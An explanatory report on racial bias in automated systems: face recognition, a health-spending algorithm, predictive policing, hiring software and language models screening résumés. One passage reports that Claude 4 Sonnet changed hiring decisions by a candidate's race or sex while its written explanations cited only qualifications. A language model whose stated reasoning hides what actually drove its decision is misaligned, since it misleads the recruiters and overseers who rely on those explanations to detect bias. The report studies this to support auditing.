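| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, so the overall Black rate of 5.5% hides how much higher the rate is for women. The white rate was 0.04%, but it rests on almost no false matches and has a margin of error as large as the rate itself, so the exact ratio between the Black and white rates is unreliable. The gap is real, however, and at a threshold of 0.70, where there are many more errors to count, the Black rate is still over four times the white rate.

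The table also shows that police could remove the racial gap in false matches by raising the threshold, but they would then miss 8% of all the people they were looking for and 13% of the Black people among them. The *Summary* doesn't give the threshold that police use, but it reports a success rate of over 99% at that setting, which suggests a threshold of 0.80 or lower. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that police forces knew of the bias and successfully lobbied to keep the system, complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

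The Information Commissioner's Office, the data regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias despite regular meetings. Quinn quotes police commissioners who knew of no one the bias had harmed, but attributed this more to luck than to design. Trained officers are supposed to check every match and look for other evidence before acting.

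The people at risk of a false match in these searches are usually those whose photographs are already in the database. Their risk depends on whom the police search for as well as on the algorithm's bias, and whom the police search for can matter more. The National Physical Laboratory calculated that if searches were spread evenly across races and sexes, Black women would make up 37% of the top false matches at a threshold of 0.70. If searches instead followed the mix of people police arrest, Black women's share would fall to 9%, while Black men's would rise from 12% to 16%.

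Newer software did far better on the same photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the intended replacement made no errors for any group across a range of thresholds. When researchers lowered the threshold until 5% of searches produced a false match, the results differed significantly by age but not by race. When they raised it until the software missed 5% of people, it missed Black people more often than Asian people. The photographs were mostly clear, and footage from a street camera may give worse results, but a large part of the British gap seems to have come from old software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police database was running version 5.5 of a product whose current version was 5.9.

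### Wrongful arrests

In January 2020 Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches from a shop. Face-recognition software had matched a poor-quality image from the shop's camera to his old driving-licence photograph, and a security contractor who had not seen the theft then picked him out of a set of photographs. He spent about 30 hours in custody. Nijeer Parks, who is also Black, spent ten days in a New Jersey jail in 2019 after a false match. By January 2025 The Washington Post had found eight people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after a face match, and most of the publicly known victims are Black.

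That fits the test results, but it is weak evidence of how much the algorithms contributed. Few cases are known, and nobody knows how many searches police run or how many arrests go unreported. Police in the US have also often searched without a similarity threshold. The software then returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, all of them wrong if the offender isn't in the database (a false alarm rate of 100%, according to Grother). In those cases, the racial pattern depends on whom police search for, who is in the database and whether officers reject the suggestions.

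False matches are hard to reject because the software picks the closest faces out of perhaps millions, so an innocent person on the list may look very much like the offender. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone on a face match alone, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one.

Face recognition mostly replaces or supplements human witnesses and officers, who are not neutral either. In a 2001 review of earlier experiments, Christian Meissner and John Brigham found that people were about one and a half times as likely to wrongly recognise an unfamiliar face of another race as one of their own. The ratio between races is much larger for the worst algorithms. But Grother considers good software far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, especially when the people are tired, untrained or looking at a group they don't know well. People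 do better with faces they know, with twins, and at spotting a small feature that rules somebody out. A good algorithm with a high threshold probably makes fewer mistakes about Black suspects than a witness, but a low threshold gives an officer more wrong faces to choose from.

### Spending as a stand-in for illness

More representative data would not have fixed the program that Ziad Obermeyer, Sendhil Mullainathan and two colleagues examined in *Science* in 2019. US hospitals and insurers used it to find patients with complex needs who would benefit from extra help, such as a dedicated nurse. By industry estimates, programs of this type were applied to about 200 million Americans a year. The bias arose as follows:

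1. The developers gave the program insurance records, including diagnoses, prescriptions and past bills, but left out race.
2. They trained it to predict how much each patient would cost in the coming year, on the assumption that the sickest patients cost the most.
3. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Among the likely reasons are that poorer patients have more trouble getting to a doctor and that Black patients have less trust in the health system, or get less treatment when they do go.
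4. The program correctly predicted this lower spending, so it gave a Black patient a lower score than an equally ill white patient.
5. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%. Black patients had to be sicker to reach either cut-off.

At the higher cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that if Black and white patients had needed to be equally ill to qualify, the Black share of the automatic group would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program was calibrated for cost, so a developer who tested only its cost predictions would have found nothing wrong.

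The researchers then trained new models on the same hospital's data, changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The researchers also worked with the manufacturer, which repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients. Predicting a combination of health and cost reduced that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

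That repair took unusually little work for such a large bias and needed no new data about Black patients, but it did require someone to compare the scores with health records, which outsiders can rarely do. Nobody appears to have published a similar audit of the product as hospitals use it today. The 84% therefore shows what the manufacturer could achieve, but the size of the present gap is unknown.

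Shazia Siddique and colleagues reviewed 63 studies of medical algorithms in 2024 and found that some algorithms reduced racial disparities, some made them worse and some made no clear difference. Removing race from a formula doesn't reliably help. The spending program never used race, and Anna Zink, Obermeyer and Emma Pierson reported in 2024 that records of family history predicted bowel cancer less well for Black patients, and that a model without race underestimated their risk.

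Doctors at the hospital could choose whom to enrol from the patients the program referred to them. Their choices corrected a small part of the bias, much less than changing the program's target would have. But because the program had already sorted the patients, the study doesn't show whom the doctors would have picked without it.

### Patrols that add to the record

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but by chance the police have recorded 52 offences in A and 48 in B. Every month the software sends the only patrol to the district with more records, and the patrol finds 10 offences wherever it goes. In one version, all new records come from the patrol, while in the other, victims also report 40 offences a month in each district.

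| | Records in A | Records in B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 52 | 48 | 52% |
| After 12 months, patrol only | 172 | 48 | 78% |
| After 12 months, patrol and victims' reports | 652 | 528 | 55% |

The patrol never visits B in either version. Victims' reports keep the distortion small but do not remove it. If the software instead divided the patrol's time in proportion to past records, A's share would stay at 52%, so the original error would persist without growing. If A had more Black residents than B, more Black people would end up with a criminal record for the same behaviour.

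In a 2018 mathematical analysis of such loops, Danielle Ensign and colleagues showed that a small difference in crime rates can eventually send every patrol to one district, and that discounting the offences patrols find themselves can prevent this. The example also assumes that patrols don't deter crime. If they do, extra patrols could reduce the number of crimes recorded in A and weaken the loop.

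The best-known evidence for the loop is a simulation. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a published version of the algorithm behind PredPol, then a leading commercial product, on drug records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. When Lum and Isaac added extra recorded crimes wherever the software sent patrols, it forecast even more crime there. But Oakland police weren't using the software, and PredPol's developers said they didn't use it to forecast drug crime because police find so much of it themselves.

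Evidence from real patrols is less clear. In a Los Angeles experiment, police followed either PredPol's forecasts or a human analyst's on randomly assigned days. Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasek and George Mohler reported in 2018 that the racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. Brantingham and Mohler had helped found PredPol, but the random assignment makes this the strongest field test available. The analyst also worked from police records, so the experiment cannot show that either set of forecasts was fair. It would also miss a feedback loop that builds up over years, because the loop would affect both kinds of day.

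Journalists at The Markup and Gizmodo obtained millions of PredPol's crime forecasts for 38 places in the United States and published an analysis in 2021. The software had mostly targeted neighbourhoods with more Black, Latino and poor residents than the surrounding area. But where the journalists could get arrest data, arrest rates in the targeted areas were about the same whether or not the software had forecast a crime that day, perhaps because officers often ignored the forecasts. This confirms that patrol suggestions were unequally distributed, but casts doubt on the next step in the loop, in which the suggestions lead to extra arrests.

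PredPol's developers said they left out arrests and used only victims' reports. This removes the most obvious source of feedback, but it can leave another bias in place. Nil-Jana Akpinar, Maria De-Arteaga and Alexandra Chouldechova showed this in 2021 with a simulation based on Bogotá, where residents of some districts report a much smaller share of the crimes they suffer. The software then sends too few patrols to those districts and too many to others, so the people harmed may be victims who get too little protection.

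No one has measured a racial error gap for these systems comparable to the figures for face recognition, because that would require knowing where unrecorded crimes took place. There is also no clear trend. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, and the company, by then called Geolitica, shut down at the end of 2023. Many police forces still send patrols to "hot spots" that human analysts pick from the same kinds of records, which can create the same loop.

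## Do automated hiring tools put some racial groups at a disadvantage?

Nobody can calculate error rates for hiring comparable to those NIST calculates for face recognition. NIST knows which photographs show the same person, but employers never find out how the applicants they rejected would have done in the job. Some researchers instead send employers invented applications and vary the details that signal race, which is the better way to isolate discrimination. Others obtain a tool's real decisions and compare how often each group gets through, which shows what happens to real applicants.

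### How employers treat equivalent résumés

In a paired audit, researchers submit two applications that are identical except for a cue to the applicant's race or sex, and compare the decisions. For the best-known study in this tradition, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent almost 5,000 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They randomly gave each résumé a name common among white Americans or one common among Black Americans, so the two sets were otherwise alike on average. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names.

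Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters ran a much larger audit for *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). Between October 2019 and April 2021 they sent about 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs to 108 very large companies. About 25% of applicants with white-sounding names heard back, against 23% of those with Black-sounding names. The gap varied widely between companies, and the fifth with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost.

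The two audits covered different kinds of employer, so the smaller gap in the later one doesn't show that discrimination has faded. When Lincoln Quillian and colleagues combined field experiments going back to 1989, they found no decline in discrimination against Black applicants. Audits are also limited because a name can suggest social class as well as race, and a reply doesn't guarantee a job. Some of the 108 companies in the 2022 audit probably used screening software, so its results aren't a purely human baseline.

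### Scores from computer games

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed how a tool from the company pymetrics screened real applicants. Their data cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics provided the data under a contract that let it remove confidential information but not veto the findings.

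The screening worked like this:

1. An employer chose at least 50 people who already held the job, and pymetrics recorded how they played a set of online games. The games measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks.
2. pymetrics trained a classifier to tell those employees' play from that of random people in its database.
3. Applicants played 12 or 16 games, and the classifier gave each of them a score between 0 and 1.
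4. Applicants who scored above 0.5 got a recommendation, and about 42% of applications fell short.
5. The employer decided whom to interview. A position attracted about 2,400 applications on average, so Bommasani and colleagues assume that employers rejected most people without a recommendation unseen.

The classifier used only gameplay data, so names and addresses could not cause a racial gap in its results. But if the employees in step 1 were mostly of one race, and played differently from other people for reasons unrelated to the job, the classifier could learn to favor their style of play.

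### The four-fifths rule, and how pooling hides a gap

To decide whether a hiring procedure needs scrutiny, US regulators divide a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, which gives the *impact ratio*. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

In a small sample, luck alone can push the ratio below 0.8, so there is also a test of statistical significance. Let s₁ be the selection rate of the most selected group and s₂ the rate of the group in question. Let n₁ and n₂ be their numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate of the two groups together. Then

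z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

The denominator is the typical size of the gap that chance would produce between two equally treated groups. If z is 1.96 or more, chance would produce a gap this large at most about 5% of the time. If 10 of 20 white applicants and 6 of 20 Black applicants get through, the impact ratio is 0.6, but z is only 1.3. With 200 of 400 and 120 of 400, the ratio is still 0.6, but z is 5.8. A position that fails both tests shows *adverse impact*.

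The result depends heavily on which decisions go into the calculation. Here is a vendor that screens for two jobs:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance job | 120 of 400 (30%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Warehouse job | 240 of 400 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 360 of 800 (45%) | 440 of 800 (55%) | 0.82 |

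Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, describes a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse work but rarely for finance. The tool fails a check for racial disparity on the finance job but passes on the vendor's combined figures, because opposite gaps offset each other, sometimes completely.

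Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled the company's recommendations and found no gap that would call for scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result from pooled data. They then tested each position separately, because US guidelines judge employers job by job. Testing hundreds of positions will throw up some failures by luck, so they applied a correction designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions it flags. These are their results for applicants who had stated their race:

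| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Ratio to the white rate | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Applications to those positions | 39,986 (25.9%) | 115,317 (14.7%) | 2,081 (1.6%) | 5,232 (0.8%) |

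Without the correction, 136 positions would have failed for Black applicants instead of 82. Either way, very few positions failed for white applicants. Sex made little difference. The software recommended 53% of Black women's applications and 52% of Black men's.

Adverse impact on Black applicants was more common in professional jobs. It appeared in about 17% of computing and mathematical positions and 14% of business and finance positions, but only 3% of sales positions. A pooled rate counts rejections from sales and software jobs equally, so it may understate how much pay Black applicants lose. The pattern across occupations is less certain than the overall one because half of the applications were for positions with no recorded occupation.

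### What the 26% figure means

The study found that 25.87% of Black applicants' applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black applicants. This figure doesn't measure how many applications the software rejected because of bias, since many of them got a recommendation and many of the others would have failed under an even-handed tool as well. The researchers' summary for Stanford HAI incorrectly gives the figure as 26% of Black applicants. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one such position was 30.7%.

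The number of decisions that would have changed is a better measure of the harm. If the software had recommended Black applicants to those positions at the same rate as the most selected group, it would have recommended 11,513 more of their applications, or about 7% of all applications from people who said they were Black. For Asian applicants the number is 29,320, or about 4%. These estimates may be somewhat high, because the most selected group at a position probably owes part of its lead to luck.

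Only 40% of applicants stated their race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect their counts to understate adverse impact. They are surely right that more applicants were affected than the table shows. It is less clear that the *rates* are too low, because people who state their race may differ from people who don't.

The applicants also came from all over the world, with London the most common city, so the study often applies an American legal standard to people American law doesn't cover. The data end in 2022. Many newer tools use language models to read résumés, and a study of games provides little evidence about them.

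These gaps appeared even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model before using it. Outside researchers funded by the company had inspected seven models and confirmed that it built in a constraint meant to do this. One possible explanation is that the correction worked on the test data but failed on the next set of people, the problem that ended Amsterdam's Smart Check. Bommasani and colleagues could not test this because they could not see how pymetrics developed its models.

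They also had no data on how well anyone performed at work. If the games measure something the job requires, the gap could reflect differences in applicants' preparation or experience, and removing it might hurt employers, but if they measure little of value, the software turned people away for no good reason. An investigator can open a discrimination case without knowing which is true, but nobody can say how unfair the gap is until that is settled.

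### Are the algorithms worse than people?

The study doesn't compare the same employers before and after they adopted the software, so it can't show that the tools "increase racial bias", as Stanford HAI's summary states. The pooled impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, close to the ratio of about 0.92 in the 2022 audit of large companies, but the two aren't directly comparable. The audit used invented applicants who were equally qualified by design, so the gap between them measures discrimination, while the people who applied through pymetrics may have differed in ways that matter for the job.

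David Autor and David Scarborough's *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (2008) compares hiring at a national retailer with more than 1,300 stores before and after it replaced informal interviews with a computer-scored personality test. Black applicants did worse on the test, but the racial mix of the people hired did not measurably change, and new employees stayed about 10% longer. Autor and Scarborough concluded that managers had probably been selecting for much the same traits in interviews, only less accurately.

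That result comes from one company more than twenty years ago, with a much simpler test. But it shows why a gap in a tool's recommendations is not enough to establish whether the tool made things worse. An employer that drops the software has to choose applicants some other way, and the audits found that ordinary hiring favours white applicants too. A tool's effect also depends on how closely recruiters follow its recommendations, which the pymetrics data do not include.

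### Rejected everywhere

People turned away by a biased recruiter at one company can apply to another. But if both companies buy their screening from the same vendor, the second application may be little more than a repeat of the first. When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, it is called *algorithmic monoculture*, and it is one way a modest bias can add up to a larger effect on society.

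pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so someone who played badly one afternoon took that performance into every application for most of a year. The models that judged the results were often similar, and 42 of them served more than one employer.

To see whether the same people kept losing, Bommasani and colleagues compared the data with what independent decisions would produce. If position 1 rejects a share r₁ of its applicants, position 2 a share r₂, and so on, then the chance that k independent positions all reject the same person is

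r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

If each position independently rejected 42% of applicants, about 3% of people who applied to four would get no recommendation. In the data, 10% got none. Part of that difference could arise because people who apply several times choose more selective positions. But the researchers' calculation used each position's actual rejection rate, and people were still rejected everywhere more often than they would be if the decisions were independent, however many applications they had made.

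The number of people involved is fairly small. About 84% of applicants applied to only one position that pymetrics screened. The study's abstract highlights that the software rejected 4% of those who applied to ten positions, but only 522 people applied to that many, so the 4% is about 20 people. Of the 35,712 who applied to exactly four, roughly 3,600 got no recommendation. These applicants may have had better luck with employers that used other vendors.

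The researchers argue that this clustering may be specific to centralised screening, because in the 2022 audit of 108 companies the share of applicants who heard from no company was close to what independent decisions would produce. That comparison is limited because the audit's invented applicants were meant to be equally appealing, so there were no weak candidates for every company to reject. Real applicants differ in their qualifications, and separate human recruiters would often reject the same people. The excess in the pymetrics data therefore combines the effect of shared software with ordinary differences between applicants, and the study cannot separate the two.

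In a simulation run at the researchers' request, pymetrics scored a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models. All 939 people with usable results were recommended by at least 52 models, so nobody was rejected by all of them. But applicants can't apply for every job. When the researchers limited people to positions like those they had applied for, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent of each other, 10 would have been enough.

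Bommasani and colleagues found that one vendor's software disadvantaged Black and Asian applicants in many positions and tended to reject the same individuals repeatedly. They do not break down by race the applicants who were rejected everywhere they applied, so their study does not show that Black applicants were especially likely to be among them. More than 60% of the 100 largest US companies were using another vendor, HireVue, by May 2023, but it is unknown whether its software disadvantages the same groups.

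### The case against Workday

In the US, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets applicants challenge a hiring tool for disparate treatment (intentional discrimination) or disparate impact (disproportionate harm to a protected group). Employers whose test has a disparate impact are liable unless they can show that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, applicants can win by pointing to an equally useful test that does less harm.

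The leading case is Mobley v. Workday. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, a large supplier of personnel systems, and was rejected every time. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the judge decided that Workday was not an employment agency but could count as the employers' agent, because they had plausibly given it the task of rejecting and advancing candidates. A vendor may therefore be liable for discrimination by its software even though its customers do the hiring.

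The age discrimination part of the case has gone furthest. In 2025 Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to sue together. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) relies on the plaintiffs' allegations and does not decide whether the software discriminated. It also records an allegation that Workday's tools incorporate pymetrics and learn only from a company's existing employees. Workday told the court that the feature at issue only connects employers to other companies' AI.

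In June 2026 Lin let most of an expanded complaint go ahead, including claims under California law. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she dropped a claim about Asian American applicants, but only because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it. The claim about Black applicants remains. Workday denies the allegations, arguing that its technology looks only at qualifications and that it tests its products for harm to protected groups. Looking only at qualifications doesn't answer a disparate-impact claim, because the pymetrics software didn't look at race either. The testing would be a good answer if the results supported it, but outsiders can't check them. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that a judge ruled in June 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the bias-testing data.

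No court has yet decided whether Workday's hiring software puts anyone at a disadvantage. A hearing on whether the case can proceed as a class action is due in March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

### Weaker federal and state rules

The federal government is trying to get rid of disparate-impact liability. President Trump opposed the doctrine in Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, and the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, stopped using it. On 9 June 2026, the department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's reading of Title VII unconstitutional. Felhaber's *U.S. Department of Justice “Declares” EEOC’s Disparate-Impact Framework Unconstitutional* notes that the opinion covers the Uniform Guidelines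 of 1978, which contain the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its guidelines.

The Justice Department argues that employers who face liability for unequal results, whatever they intended, will protect themselves by hiring according to race. The argument has some merit, because using separate cut-offs for each racial group to equalise selection rates is itself disparate treatment. But a developer may not know that its product disadvantages anyone, so a law that punished only deliberate discrimination would rarely apply to a gap like the one in the pymetrics data.

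The opinion does not change the statute. Applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves or sue under state law, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out, so the Workday case can continue. In practice, the opinion may affect whether employers test their hiring procedures for unintended bias. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes their uncertainty about whether to continue. An employer that stops testing would have no way of noticing a gap like those at the 82 positions.

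Colorado has also scaled back its rules, repealing its 2024 AI law in May 2026 before it took effect. That law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The replacement drops that duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It requires companies to tell people about automated decisions on matters such as jobs. People harmed by a decision can correct wrong information and in some cases have a human reconsider the decision, but only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The right to correct errors would not help an applicant whose game scores are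 accurate but whom the model underrates.

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, is closer to what researchers want because it requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish the impact ratios. But the law sets no minimum ratio, and employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The city's guidance also lets a vendor combine data from many employers. That method hid the gaps at pymetrics, whose software would have looked fine with an overall ratio of 0.90.

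The European Union's AI Act classifies hiring software as high-risk. Developers will have to manage risks, check their training data for bias and make human oversight possible, while employers will have to monitor the tools and tell applicants about them. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Bommasani and colleagues. But in May 2026, EU institutions reached a political agreement to delay the Act, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The European Commission had proposed delaying the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027.

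## When language models judge people, which groups do they favour?

The pymetrics software used only data on how people played games. A résumé gives a language model names, colleges and the applicant's own sentences, any of which can reveal race or sex. Researchers can test cheaply whether these details affect the model's judgements by running paired audits on the model instead of on employers.

Much of the apparent conflict between published results comes from differences in the models and in the tasks researchers gave them. Since 2024, most chatbots asked to accept or reject a named applicant have slightly favoured Black and female applicants. But language models also judge people who write in African American English more harshly.

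### Ranking résumés by similarity

The usual evidence that AI favours white applicants is Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024). Each of its tests checked whether one group was over-represented among the top 10% of résumés for an occupation. White-associated names did significantly better in 85.1% of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. White men's names did better than Black men's in every test comparing the two. The 85.1% measures how often white-associated names had an advantage, not how large it was.

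The simulation used *embedding models*, which only turn text into numbers for a program to compare, and did not ask them whether an applicant was suitable. Changing the name on a résumé shifts these numbers a little, which can be enough to move the résumé across the cut-off. Developers tune these models mainly to match related texts, so the post-training that shapes how a chatbot talks about race probably has little influence. All three models were built on Mistral-7B, so their results are not fully independent evidence.

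Which group did better depended on the names the researchers picked. In the main tests, the white names were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black men's names, roughly in line with the two groups' shares of the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan chose white and Black names that were equally common, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. So the models may have been responding largely to how common a name was. Real applicants could still lose out, because the first set of names was closer to what an employer would receive. But the 85.1% figure from the main tests is poor evidence that the models had absorbed a preference for white people.

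### The reversal after GPT-3.5

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 chat models to decide whether to offer job candidates a phone interview. They copied the design of the 2022 audit of large US employers, using 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs. Each model assessed four pairs of invented candidates per advertisement, or 24,024 pairs in total. The candidates in a pair differed only in their names, one typically white and the other typically Black. The model was told to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" for one candidate at a time.

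In most pairs, both candidates got the same answer. The gap comes entirely from the *discordant pairs*, in which only one of them got a yes. If b is the number of pairs in which only the white candidate advanced, and c the number in which only the Black candidate did, then

gap = (b − c) ÷ number of pairs

For GPT-3.5-turbo, that is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. Here are six of the 14 models, with negative gaps favouring Black names:

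| Model | Candidates advanced | Only white advanced (b) | Only Black advanced (c) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |

If a model leaned neither way, b and c would be about equal. To check whether luck could explain the difference, Gao and colleagues calculated

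(|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

Luck alone pushes this above 3.84 only about 5% of the time. It comes to 186 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.6 for GPT-5.4-mini.

GPT-3.5-turbo, from May 2023, was the oldest model and the only one that favoured white names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine gaps are small enough that they could be flukes, given how many models the researchers tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models with results favoured women. The largest gap between the sexes was 5.80 points, in Claude 3 Haiku. It advanced roughly 22% of the men and 28% of the women, which is right at the limit of the four-fifths rule.

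Other research also finds that newer models lean towards Black and female candidates. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) found moderate gaps that mostly persisted when the prompt or the application materials changed. According to a summary by Knowledge at Wharton, 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rated women and minorities slightly above white men, often by a few percentage points.

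The evidence for the other half of the reversal is weaker, because only one model in the study predates 2024. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first overcorrected a bias learned from human writing and then became more precise, but this is also a guess, because they did not compare any model before and after post-training. The claim that post-training became more precise relies on OpenAI's models. GLM-5.1, from April 2026, is the newest model in the study, yet it has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. Two Llama models released four months apart in 2024 also differ widely, with gaps of 3.01 and 0.16 points.

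Names can affect a model's decisions even when the gap between races is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to otherwise identical candidates in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4%, compared with 5.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Some of those differences may be random, since models don't always repeat an answer even on settings meant to remove randomness. But the name may well have changed many decisions without consistently helping either race. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included résumés with no name and found a related effect. One Gemini model marked down an underqualified candidate when the résumé had a name of any race, while one Claude model gave a well-qualified candidate a higher score when the résumé had a man's or woman's name.

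### Realistic prompts bring out larger gaps

Gao and colleagues told the models very little about the employer. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested prompts more like those a company might write. They started from simple tests in which earlier researchers had found that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove bias. They got a similar result, with gaps close to zero when they used four such instructions of varying length.

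The researchers then kept the instructions and added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap in one Mistral model rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Deleting phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds from Meta's description made little difference, so those phrases don't seem to explain the direction of the gaps.

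Asking the commercial models to reason in writing before answering removed the gap, but it returned when Karvonen and Marks told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's race or sex changed. Its explanations never mentioned either and made only ordinary comments about qualifications, so reading them would not have helped a recruiter detect the bias.

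Deleting names from résumés would not stop language models from favouring candidates by race. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Open models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. A college can signal things other than race, but editing the models' internal representations of race greatly reduced the gap.

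### Removing race from the model's calculations

That edit changes the model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers that it computes at each layer as it processes a text. It works like this:

1. Run the model on invented texts about people of different races, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, adjusting for how much each number normally varies. The result is a direction in which the two groups' activations differ.
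3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. When the model reads a real résumé, move every activation to the midpoint along that direction, and leave the rest of it alone.

In symbols, if v is an activation, u is the direction (scaled to a length of 1) and b is the midpoint, the new activation is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

v·u is the activation's position along the direction. If texts about white candidates average 4 and texts about Black candidates average 2, b is 3. An activation at 4.5 moves down by 1.5, one at 2 moves up by 1, and both end at 3. The groups can then no longer be distinguished along that direction in later calculations. Karvonen and Marks did the same for sex, at every layer and for every piece of the text.

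The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, depending on the model. Directions found in short invented texts also worked on real résumés, which is encouraging because Amsterdam's correction to Smart Check failed when the city moved to new applications. But nobody in this experiment was applying for a real job, and the edit covered only Black and white candidates and two sexes.

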